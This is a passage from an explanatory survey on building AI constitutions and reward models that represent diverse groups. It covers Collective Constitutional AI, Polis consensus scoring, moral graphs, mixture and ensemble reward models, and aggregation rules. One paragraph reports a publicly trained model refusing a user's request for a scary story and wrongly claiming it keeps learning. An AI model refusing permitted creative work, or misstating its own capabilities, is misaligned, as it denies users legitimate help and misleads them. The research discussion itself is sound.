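More data helps only if it distinguishes between possible explanations of people's choices. If considerate replies are usually longer, "choose the more considerate reply" and "choose the longer reply" will make nearly the same predictions across thousands of comparisons. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and that a principle which predicts people's choices need not be the one they used. They tested possible biases on about 13,000 comparisons,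 including "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity", which few people would endorse as a principle. It predicted 57% of the relevant choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and 58% of those from PRISM.

This matters more when a constitution represents a group. A developer who writes "this group wants longer answers" based on a correlation may be attributing to its members a value they don't hold.

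### Adding reasons and stated values

Bell and colleagues' own method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses what people wrote as well as what they chose. It produces contextual principles from the reasons HelpSteer2 annotators gave for their preferences, and general principles from PRISM participants' descriptions of how AI should behave, which they wrote before trying any of the models.

The second source covers concerns that rarely come up when people rate responses. Raters have no reason to object to vile content if the model already refuses to write it. Bell and colleagues counted keywords in both datasets and found terms related to fairness in 11.5% of the PRISM descriptions but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. The figures for safety were 10.7% and 2.5%.

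For the contextual principles, a language model first rewrites each reason as one or more general principles. Hierarchical clustering groups the results, and another model summarises the five principles closest to the average of each cluster. Inverse Constitutional AI picks one member at random instead, so a summary of five should depend less on luck. When Bell and colleagues summarised whole clusters, some of the resulting principles were long lists of details. The remaining step is to score each summary by how well it predicts people's choices:

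$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{relevant comparisons} + 9}$$

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that are rarely relevant. A principle that is correct on 9 out of 10 comparisons scores 9/19, or 0.47, while one that is correct on 600 out of 1,000 scores 600/1,009, or 0.59.

The general principles go through a similar process. A model splits each person's description into separate principles. For example, one participant wanted the AI to be friendly, to avoid vile responses and to remember past conversations, which became three principles. Bell and colleagues group these with proportionally fair clustering. They advise against using this method for the contextual principles, because the prompts that annotators received largely determined what they wrote about. An annotator whose main concern was privacy might never have seen a prompt about it.

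There are no choices to test the general principles against, so the method ranks clusters by the mean squared distance of their statements from the cluster's centre, with the tightest clusters first. Bell and colleagues treat tightness as a rough stand-in for consensus, but it measures how similarly people phrased a principle, not how many support it. A cluster of three people who wrote almost the same sentence could rank above a cluster of 200 who expressed a common concern in different words.

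The final constitution takes the top five principles from each source, so fair clustering doesn't guarantee that every group is represented in it. A group may get its own cluster and a well-written summary of its view, but still have that view reflected in none of the ten principles. The researchers chose ten to make the constitution easy to evaluate and suggest using many more in practice.

### How people judged the results

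Bell and colleagues compared their constitution with a baseline from Inverse Constitutional AI. They used the same language model to generate candidate principles for both and gave the baseline 622 clusters to match their own method. The baseline's ten principles were mostly about clarity and detail, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and "Use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration". Their constitution also included some principles about style, but others required the model to act impartially and avoid false or harmful information.

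They showed both lists to 51 people.

| Question | Preferred the new constitution | Preferred the baseline | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI used by Americans | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Better moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| More acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The advantage disappeared when another 50 people each rated six principles individually, three from each list, without seeing the full lists. The baseline's principles scored slightly higher on average on every measure. For personal use, they averaged 4.57 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the new ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

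Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. This may be because a list can be repetitive. Almost everyone approves of a clear answer, so ten principles about clarity would each score well, but a person who sees all ten together notices that none of them deals with falsehood or harm. Participants' comments fit this explanation. Factual accuracy was the most common reason they gave for preferring a constitution, but the factual principle ranked only tenth of the 20 when people rated them separately. So a developer can't assemble a good constitution just by choosing the principles that people rate highest individually.

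The researchers also trained a version of Mistral 7B on each constitution. The models scored 62.4% and 62.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and their scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, were almost as close. Members of the team also gave the models 100 prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and judged that 11% of the new model's responses contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% of the baseline's. Standard benchmarks can therefore miss a difference that matters to users, though outside raters didn't check the team's judgments.

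These results don't show that the clustering was responsible. The new method used people's reasons and the PRISM descriptions, whereas the baseline used only choices from HelpSteer2. The new method also summarised clusters instead of sampling from them. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and PRISM covers those subjects much better than HelpSteer2 does. A test of the clustering would have to give both methods the same text and change only how they group it.

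Bell and colleagues describe the output as only a candidate for the affected people to discuss and ratify. The scores used to select the principles do not amount to human approval, because nobody who supplied the data saw the final wording.

### Letting the public write and vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does show people the statements. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to draw up a constitution with 1,002 American adults. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but couldn't be matched on race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. The team invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. The participants therefore represented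 Americans who were already following the subject.

The team supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't satisfy, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. The average participant had voted on fewer than one in seven of them, so most of the vote table was blank.

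Polis's standard method divided the participants into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The team then ranked the statements by their support in both groups and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged overlapping statements by hand and turned each into an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished document had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's. It placed more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity, on presenting all sides and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

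### Group-informed consensus

The ranking measure came from Polis, and its purpose is to prevent a large group from outvoting a small one. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the calculation. For each group, count the people who agreed with a statement and divide by the number who voted on it. Then multiply the results for all groups:

$$\text{GIC}(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g(s)+1}{N_g(s)+2}$$

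A_g(s) is the number of people in group g who agreed with statement s, and N_g(s) is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted on the statement, and they limit the effect of the first few votes.

Suppose one group contains 90% of the participants and the other 10%, and that both are large enough for the added numbers to be negligible. If 90% of the large group and 10% of the small group approve of a statement, its overall support is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but its score is only 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). A statement that 60% of each group approve of scores 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), so it ranks much higher even though its overall support is 22 points lower. The formula does not weight groups by size, so a small group that is united against a statement can keep it off the list.

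A minority has this power only if the clustering separates it from the majority. Suppose 90 people agree with a statement and 10 disagree. If the algorithm forms two groups of 50, with all 10 opponents in one of them, the score is (51/52) × (41/52), or 0.77. If it forms groups of 50, 40 and 10, with the opponents in a group of their own, the same votes give a score of 0.08. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 80% approval in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the measure can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

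*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula can also favour a small group more than its purpose seems to require. In the paper's example, two groups make up 70% and 30% of the participants, and two statements each have 60% support overall. The first statement has 60% approval in both groups and scores 0.36. Everyone in the smaller group approves the second, but only 43% of the larger group does, and it scores 0.43. Polis would rank the second statement higher even though most of the larger group didn't approve it. Remesh, another consultation platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, which puts the first statement ahead by 0.60 to 0.43.

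Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single division into groups. To score a statement, they propose taking each of the other statements in turn, splitting the participants into those who approve it and those who don't, and measuring how much support the scored statement has on both sides. The final score is the average over all these splits. One version, called pairwise disagreement, rewards a statement when pairs of people who approve it disagree about many other statements. In tests on votes from French presidential elections and from Polis, their scores were considerably less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's.

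This removes the risk that a single clustering misses a minority, but it also weakens the minority's veto. If a small community differs from everyone else on only one of 275 statements, the split that reveals it makes up less than half a percent of the average.

### What consensus leaves out

In the American exercise, the lowest score among the included statements was about 0.723. There were two groups, and neither approval rate could exceed 100%, so a statement needed at least 72% approval in each group. If the two rates were equal, it needed 85% in both.

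*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of rule by the majority. That is a fair description of what happened within each of the two groups, but not quite right between them, since the smaller group could block anything. A view held by 5% of participants had no protection unless those people formed their own group, and Polis found only two groups.

The process also left out of the constitution whatever the two groups disagreed about. The statements that failed for lack of consensus included one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Each might have been a reasonable reference preference for some participants. Collective Constitutional AI thus clusters people to find what they share, whereas the six-step proposal would give each cluster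 its own principle. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) is closer to that proposal because it allows several statements that represent distinct opinions, instead of seeking a single consensus statement for the whole group.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation among the 275 statements. They scored each statement by subtracting the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing from 1, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a vote of about 87% to 13% if nobody passes. They take this as a sign that public participation could bridge partisan divides. But abstract statements are easy to agree with. Two people can both want the AI to be "as unbiased and objective as possible" and disagree about whether a particular answer on abortion is biased. Huang and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest also asking people to judge specific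 cases.

### How the publicly trained model differed

Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own, keeping the other data and settings the same. The two performed almost equally on general knowledge and mathematics. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and rated the company's version slightly more harmless. The gap was 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so the company's version would be rated more harmless in about 53% of comparisons.

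The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of the BBQ test, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. This fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, though the experiment can't show which principle caused the reduction.

On survey questions about politics, the public model matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the company's did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the public model declining to give opinions more often, which a constitution that stresses impartiality would encourage. The participants had asked for an AI that keeps its opinions to itself, so a test that compares a model's opinions with the population's would score the model lower for doing what they had voted for.

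The team also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, while the company's model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. Some of the public model's other answers were less attractive. The public's constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public model refused a user's request for a very scary story. Another principle favours responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model claimed to be continuously learning and getting smarter, while the company's model said it couldn't improve over time.

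People who voted for the principle of choosing the least scary response were probably not thinking of horror fiction. They saw no examples of model behaviour when they voted, so they couldn't see how a principle would work in practice. The constitution also didn't rank its principles, and Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between them, such as when being helpful meant being scary. They had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

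### Linking values instead of clustering people

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that Collective Constitutional AI gathers comments rather than values. They list examples such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice", and ask what value a person expresses by agreeing with them. The second example is unfair, since Huang and colleagues had rejected that statement for lack of support. But the complaint about vagueness is right, because the constitution tells the model to choose the response that "has the most good qualities" and, elsewhere, the one that is "most acceptable".

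Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in making choices and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. When someone chooses a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, wanting a place intimate enough for a real conversation reflects a value in this sense, while needing one that is open is only practical.

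The method has three steps.

1. Give participants a specific request that a user might make. A chatbot interviews each person about what the AI should consider in answering it.
2. Write the result on a "values card", which describes concretely what the person would attend to.
3. Show participants pairs of cards and ask which value is wiser in that situation. Each judgment adds a link from one card to the other, and the links together form the moral graph.

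One of the requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A participant's card might have been about helping her find actions that affirm her autonomy, or about helping her find people with more life experience who could offer perspective. These two cards are closer together than "pro-choice" and "follow the religious leader", and one answer could respect both. They are also more precise than anything in the public constitution, because they apply to a particular kind of situation and a reader can check whether an answer follows them.

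Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. A similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if other participants hadn't judged their value the wisest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it often ranked highest, although nobody had designated them as experts. A method that counted supporters might have missed these values, since such women would be a small part of any general sample.

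The graph avoids many of the difficulties of clustering people. Nobody has to choose the number of groups, and someone can side with one set of participants on abortion and another on parenting. Participants can also recognise that another person's value is wiser than their own, which a table of agreement and disagreement cannot record.

But the graph doesn't protect minority views. If most people judge a small religious community's value to be less wise than the alternatives, it will rank low however firmly the community holds it, and there is no group score to block the result. About 11% of participants did not report feeling well represented, and the overall figure doesn't show whether they shared a viewpoint. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for future work, so participants judged the process and the graph, not a model's answers.

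## From clusters to a small set of reward models

A developer who trains with RLHF can represent each cluster with a reward model instead of a written principle. The simplest way is to cluster the raters first and then train one reward model on each cluster's choices. But this fixes the groups before anyone knows which grouping best predicts their choices. Some methods therefore find the groups and fit the reward models at the same time, while others use no groups.

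### Fitting the models when the groups are unknown

Mixture fitting is a way to train a reward model for each group of raters when the developer doesn't know in advance who belongs to which group. It alternates between matching each rater with the reward model that best predicts their choices and retraining each model on the raters matched to it. Each task is straightforward given the result of the other. K-means alternates in much the same way between assigning people to clusters and moving the cluster centres. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method for language models, fits its reward models this way, then trains the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. The procedure has five steps.

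1. Start with k different reward models, for example by training each on a random subset of raters.
2. For every rater and every model, multiply together the probabilities that the model gave to the choices the rater actually made. The product is the rater's likelihood under that model.
3. Assign each rater to the model with the highest likelihood.
4. Retrain each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.
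5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the assignments settle.

The probability that rater i belongs to group j is

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j L_{ij}}{\sum_{l} \rho_l L_{il}}$$

where L_ij is the likelihood from step 2 and ρ_j is the share of people expected in group j. Suppose there are two equally large groups and a rater makes five choices. Model A gave each of these choices a probability of 0.8, and model B gave each 0.6. The likelihoods are 0.8⁵ and 0.6⁵, or 0.33 and 0.08, so the rater belongs to group A with a probability of 0.81. After one such choice the probability would be only 0.57, and after 20 it would be 0.997. The method therefore needs several choices from each rater and a record of who made them.

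Like k-means, mixture fitting can overlook a small group, because it selects the models that best fit everyone's choices combined. Suppose 98 of 100 people always prefer a secular answer to a religious one, and the other two always prefer the religious one. Between a long answer and a short one, half of the 100 choose the long one 75% of the time, and the other half 25% of the time. Each half includes one of the two people who prefer religious answers.

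The developer can fit two reward models. If one is fit to the two religious people, both models predict an even split on length, which adds 13.1 nats of log loss across the population for each comparison about length. If the models instead divide people by their preference on length, both predict a 98/2 split on religion, which adds 9.8 nats for each comparison about religion. With equal numbers of the two kinds of comparison, the best fit is a pair of models that differ on length and agree on religion.

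### Clustering the users of a robot

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies mixture fitting to machines such as powered exoskeletons, which help people walk. American regulations require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical exoskeletons, so a manufacturer could hardly certify a separately trained controller for every user, but it might be able to certify three or five.

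Their method, PREC, makes two changes to the standard procedure. First, it trains a shared network to predict how the robot's state will change, using recordings of movement rather than ratings. Each group then needs only its own small network to turn the shared network's representation into a reward, which takes fewer ratings to train. Second, PREC counts each user's ratings in full towards their own group's model and at 5% towards every other model, which keeps a model with few users from fitting their ratings too closely. Kim and colleagues prove that repeating the procedure's two steps never worsens the quantity that PREC maximises, a lower bound on the likelihood of the ratings. As with k-means, PREC may still not find the best grouping.

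The 5% leak is risky for minorities in a large population. If 20 people out of 1,000 form a group, the other 980 contribute as much to its model as 49 full members would. When everyone gives the same number of ratings, any group smaller than about 4.8% of the population has less influence on its own model than outsiders do.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users, who each gave different weights to three features of the robot's movement. For two of the robots, the features were stable posture, a steady direction and keeping to a target speed. To test clustering, each user labelled 50 short clips as good or bad. With two groups, PREC's clusters had an average silhouette score of 0.64, measured on the users' true weights, and the best alternatives scored 0.62. With five groups, PREC scored 0.54 and the best alternative 0.27, even though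 that alternative had access to the three features and PREC did not. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to PREC's pooling of data across users. The other methods first estimated each user's preferences from that user's labels alone, so errors in those estimates carried over into the clustering.

They then trained a controller for each group and scored its behaviour by each user's own weights. With accurate labels, three or five controllers did better than either one shared controller or methods that modelled each user separately, both on average and for the worst-off 30% of users. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers added noise that changed 16% or 28% of the labels. On one robot, removing the leak lowered the worst-off users' score from 0.481 to 0.364, so the leak seems to have helped more than it harmed with only 30 users.

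Clustering still left large gaps between users. On the four-legged robot, the complete method averaged 0.468 across all users but only 0.165 for the worst-off 30%. It is also unclear how well the results would apply to real people, whose preferences may not reduce to three weights. Kim and colleagues plan to test the method with real human preferences and physical robots.

### Shared values with different weights

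Two raters may disagree because they give different importance to safety, or because they mean different things by it. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate these by asking each participant two kinds of question about a pair of behaviours: which one better serves each named value, and which one the participant prefers overall. Answers about the named values train one reward function per value, which everyone shares. The overall preferences determine how much weight each group gives to each value:

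$$R_g = \sum_{v} w_{gv} R_v$$

Here R_v is the shared reward for value v, and w_gv is the weight that group g gives that value. This model is easier to interpret than an ordinary reward model because a group's entire viewpoint is a short list of percentages. In one run, the algorithm gave one group of simulated firefighters weights of 55% for professionalism and 45% for proximity, the value of saving lives at all costs.

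Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge a grouping by two measures. Representativeness is the share of a participant's comparisons on which the group's weights reproduce that participant's preference, averaged over participants. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low when two groups are nearly redundant. The algorithm searches for a grouping that balances the two, and it can use fewer groups than the maximum the researchers set.

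The researchers tested the algorithm on two simulated societies, ten times each. The firefighter society had 15 agents with five different sets of weights. The algorithm found four groups in eight runs and five in the other two, with an average representativeness of 96.8%. An existing method that learns behaviours for the whole range of possible weights reached 92.2%, usually with only two or three groups. In the other society, 28 agents with 14 different sets of weights balanced achievement, safety and comfort while driving. The algorithm represented them with four to six groups and reproduced 90.8% of their preferences, compared with 89.0% for the existing method.

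The average can be high even when a group is badly served, since getting every preference wrong for two of the 28 driving agents would have lowered it by only seven points. Giving groups separate reward functions also does not guarantee that they will be treated differently, since the algorithm sometimes learned two groups with distinct preferences whose reward functions produced the same behaviour.

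The approach depends on people nearly agreeing about what each value means. In the simulations, all agents shared one definition of each value, which left untested what happens when people disagree about whether a particular act is safe. For a chatbot, such disagreements may be as common as disagreements about priorities.

### Matching the shares without finding the groups

Mixture fitting places each person in the same group for every question. But someone may side with one set of people on religion and another on economics, and many datasets don't record who made which choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore use neither groups nor raters' identities. They look for an ensemble, a set of reward functions with weights that add up to one. The weighted share of functions that score one response above another should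 match the share of people who prefer that response.

Let p*(x, y₁, y₂) be the share of people who prefer response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x. The ensemble's share is the total weight of the reward functions that score y₁ higher:

$$\hat{p}(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

Here r_j is the j-th reward function, α_j is its weight, and the bracket counts as 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared gap is at most ε:

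$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p} - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose three reward functions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third score response A higher than response B. The ensemble's share for A is 0.5 + 0.2, or 70%. If 72% of people prefer A, the squared error on this comparison is 0.02², or 0.0004.

The average covers prompts from a chosen distribution and pairs of responses written by the starting model. If that model rarely writes religious answers, comparisons involving them barely affect the score. Meta's survey found that language models often fail to offer such answers, so an ensemble could be well calibrated on a model's usual responses and still be wrong about the ones some people most want.

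### Why the real groups stay hidden

Pooled choices don't show which opinions go together, a limit they share with the survey totals used to fit simulated respondents. Suppose ten unrelated issues each divide a population in half, so that all 1,024 combinations of opinions are equally common, and every comparison concerns one issue. Two equally weighted reward functions that take opposite sides on every issue are perfectly calibrated to this population, because they split evenly on every comparison, just as the population does. Yet fewer than 0.2% of people hold either combination of opinions.

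Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same shares, so no algorithm can identify the true mixture from any number of pooled comparisons. They aim instead for any calibrated ensemble, which helps explain how the ensemble can be so small. Its members need not correspond to real people or groups.

Pairwise comparisons can also fail to show which response people like best. If half a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same is true of a second population in which half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Nobody in the first population puts B first, but half of the second does. An ensemble built from the first population's two rankings would be perfectly calibrated for the second, yet neither of its reward functions would choose B. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit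 and say that overcoming it would require people to rank more responses at once or pick the best of a larger set.

### How many reward functions are enough

A perfectly calibrated ensemble always exists, and for m responses it needs at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 reward functions, or 46 for ten responses. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every share, no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

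Finding a perfect ensemble is hard because some sets of shares are impossible. For example, 90% of people can't prefer A to B while 90% prefer B to C and 90% prefer C to A. Anyone with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of these preferences, so the three shares can't add up to more than 200%. A fast method for finding perfect ensembles would also show which sets of shares are possible, and that would be enough to solve the well-known hard problem of ordering items while violating as few pairwise requirements as possible.

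Approximate calibration needs surprisingly few reward functions. Imagine that every person has a reward function that perfectly describes their preferences, and draw k people at random. If a share p of the population prefers the first response, the number of people in the draw who prefer it follows a binomial distribution with variance kp(1−p). Dividing by k to get a share gives an expected squared error of

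$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

The right-hand side is reached when people split evenly. Since the average random draw has an error of at most 1/(4k), at least one draw must do that well. An ensemble of 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, is therefore enough for an error of ε. With 25 functions, the squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. The size of the population doesn't matter, and neither does the number of prompts. (The argument proves that a good ensemble exists, but a developer can't carry out the draw, because nobody has people's complete reward functions.)

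### A calibrated ensemble can omit a minority

If 2% of people hold a view, a random draw of 25 people has a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of including none of them. Leaving them out has little effect on the error measure. On a comparison where only they differ from everyone else, it gives a squared error of 0.02², or 0.0004, which is 25 times smaller than the target of 0.01. The draw would need 149 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

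An ensemble can also leave out much larger groups and still meet the target. One that leaves out 10% of the population on every comparison has an error of 0.1², or 0.01, which just meets it. If 40% of the population differs from the rest on only one topic, and that topic makes up one comparison in 20, an ensemble that leaves out their views on it can have an average error of 0.4²/20, or 0.008. A developer who cares about such a topic would have to measure calibration on it separately.

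When the draw does include someone with the 2% view, that person's reward function gets a weight of 4%, twice the view's true share. Unequal weights could correct this, and a developer could add a function for the minority with a weight of 2%. But, as with oversampling, the developer would first have to know about the minority, which is harder to find when the data don't include identities.

### Training an ensemble

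Since finding the best ensemble directly is impractical, Halpern and colleagues build one step by step.

1. Train a reward model to match the share of raters who preferred each response, instead of only the majority's choice.
2. For every comparison, subtract the ensemble's current share from the raters' share. The difference is the residual.
3. Train another reward model to match the residuals.
4. Add it to the ensemble and recalculate all the weights to minimise the error.
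5. Repeat from step 2 until the ensemble is large enough or stops improving on comparisons held back from training.

They trained ensembles of eight reward models, each based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Average judgments per comparison | Average share choosing the majority's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
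| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

The judgments in PersonalLLM came from models instead of people. On all four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single function that casts an all-or-nothing vote. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. If 70% of people prefer a response, a function that always picks the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09, however well it is trained. An ordinary reward model can give that response a 70% probability of being preferred and have no error. Halpern and colleagues count only which response each function scores higher because a language model trained with a weak penalty mostly follows that order. Trained this way on an ordinary reward model, a language model would also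 drop the minority's answer, but a calibrated ensemble would produce several language models that disagree. The experiment measured the reward models and didn't train those language models.

The reported errors also include noise from having few raters. Even a perfect ensemble would show an average error of p(1−p)/n when n people judge each comparison. With four judges and an evenly divided population, that is 0.0625, more than six times the target in the earlier example. This noise is the same for every ensemble, so the results can be used to rank the ensembles, but not to measure how close any of them comes to the true shares.

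To see whether the eight models differed, the researchers had them rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings varied considerably, especially outside the Reddit summary dataset. But a model trained on the errors of earlier models need not represent a viewpoint that anyone holds. It may combine one group's taste in humour with another's view of religion if that improves the overall fit.

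### Removing outliers

A calibrated ensemble might contain a reward function that most people would find extreme. Halpern and colleagues measure this with a disagreement score, Φ, the probability that the function and a randomly chosen person prefer different responses in a random comparison. Where people disagree a lot, every function has a high score, so they compare each one with the lowest score that any function could achieve, Φ_min. For a chosen number b of at least 2, a function is an outlier if

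$$\Phi > b\,\Phi_{\min} + (b+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

They prove that outliers can make up at most 1/(b−1) of the weight in an ε-calibrated ensemble, and that a developer can remove them and still have an error of at most (√ε + 1/(b−1))². The limit on outliers comes from comparing each member with the function that disagrees least with the ensemble as a whole. By Markov's inequality, members that disagree with this function at least b−1 times as often as the average can have at most 1/(b−1) of the weight, because a larger share would raise the average itself.

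Suppose 98% of people agree on everything and the other 2% always prefer the opposite response. The majority's reward function has a disagreement score of 0.02 and the minority's has a score of 0.98. With ε = 0.0001 and b = 11, any function with a score above 0.34 is an outlier, including the minority's. Removing it adds only 0.0004 to the error of an otherwise perfect ensemble. The theorem is reassuring if the 2% want help with fraud, but much less so if they belong to a small religious community. The score measures how often a function disagrees with people, not how harmful it is, so whether a developer is justified in excluding it is a separate question.

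The test can also miss harmful functions. A function that agrees with the majority on 99% of comparisons and scores the crueller response higher on the other 1% would have an unremarkable disagreement score. And where people are deeply divided, the test can't flag any function. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of raters chose the majority's response, so every function's disagreement score must be between 37% and 63%, but the threshold would be at least 74% even with b = 2.

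The removal procedure ranks the functions by how much they disagree with the ensemble and deletes those that disagree most, up to 1/(b−1) of the total weight, whether or not they meet the definition of an outlier. With 25 equally weighted functions and b = 11, it would always delete two.

### A reward function for each person

Per-person methods avoid both the grouping and the mixing of different people's preferences. The best-known early example is variational preference learning, or VPL, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. It doesn't train a separate reward model from scratch for everyone. One network, the encoder, reads several choices made by the same person and produces a list of numbers, z, that summarises that person's preferences. A shared reward model then uses z when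 it scores a response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,z) - r(x,y_2,z)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a term for who is choosing. The encoder produces a range of plausible values for z, rather than one, to represent uncertainty about the person. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the encoder for moving z far from a common starting distribution. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder calculates z from the answers without retraining. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

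Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on language with simulated users. In one dataset, two users agreed on the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about the two in the middle. An ordinary reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 95% of all the choices but only 63% of those the users disagreed on, while VPL predicted all of them. In a harder test, one user preferred the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. The ordinary model did no better than chance, while VPL predicted 75% of the choices. With four types of user, VPL predicted 61% and the ordinary model 53%. The researchers had removed comparisons on which all the users agreed, so the gains would be smaller on typical data.

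VPL did less well in Kim and colleagues' robot experiments, where they adapted it for comparison with PREC. They argue that 50 to 100 noisy labels per user were too few to determine each person's z. Having only 30 users may have contributed, since the encoder had few examples of how people can differ. Both studies used simulated users, so they don't show how many choices a real person would have to make before a personal reward function outperformed a shared one.

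Personalisation also poses a social risk that prediction scores don't measure. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small, partly because fitting a model closely to each user could reinforce that person's biases and create echo chambers.

### What data each method needs

The choice of method depends partly on how a developer has spread its raters across comparisons.

| Method | What the data must contain | What the method loses |
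|---|---|---|
| Mixture of groups | Several choices from each identified rater | Differences within a group, and small groups that have to share a model |
| Calibrated ensemble | Several raters for each comparison, but no identities | Which preferences go together, and who holds them |
| Per-person rewards | Several choices from each identified rater and from every new user | A short list that people can inspect, and accuracy when each person has made few choices |

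InstructGPT's data suit a mixture better than an ensemble because most comparisons had only one judge. PRISM records who made each choice, but it suits none of the three methods well because it has only about six choices per participant and few repeated prompts. Community Alignment averages about 65 comparisons per rater and has many prompts with at least ten judges, so researchers could use it to fit all three methods to the same population. They could then check whether the calibrated ensemble leaves out any group that the mixture finds.

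## Combining the groups into one decision

Clustering can show a developer what each group wants, but if a model is to give everyone the same answer, the developer still has to settle conflicts between the groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that pluralistic methods in general change the electorate, but that this alone doesn't solve the problems of combining its votes. Better sampling doesn't solve them either. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects or reweights feedback to make it demographically representative, but explicitly leaves open the general problem of combining preferences.

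### Three rules and three winners

Suppose there are three groups, and each group's reward model has scored three possible responses to a prompt.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 50% of people | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Score from 30% of people | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Score from 20% of people | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| People who like it best | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Average weighted by group size | 5.4 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
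| Lowest score from any group | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The plurality rule picks the response with the most first choices, which is A. It needs only each group's favourite, so it works even when the scores are unreliable. But it ignores everything below first place, so it would pick A whether the 30% scored it 0 or 8.

Averaging picks B. Averaging accounts for how strongly people feel: the 50% lose three points by getting B instead of A, while the 30% gain nine. But gains to large groups can outweigh a severe loss to a small one. B is the worst response for the 20%, and even if they scored it 0, it would still win with an average of 6.2.

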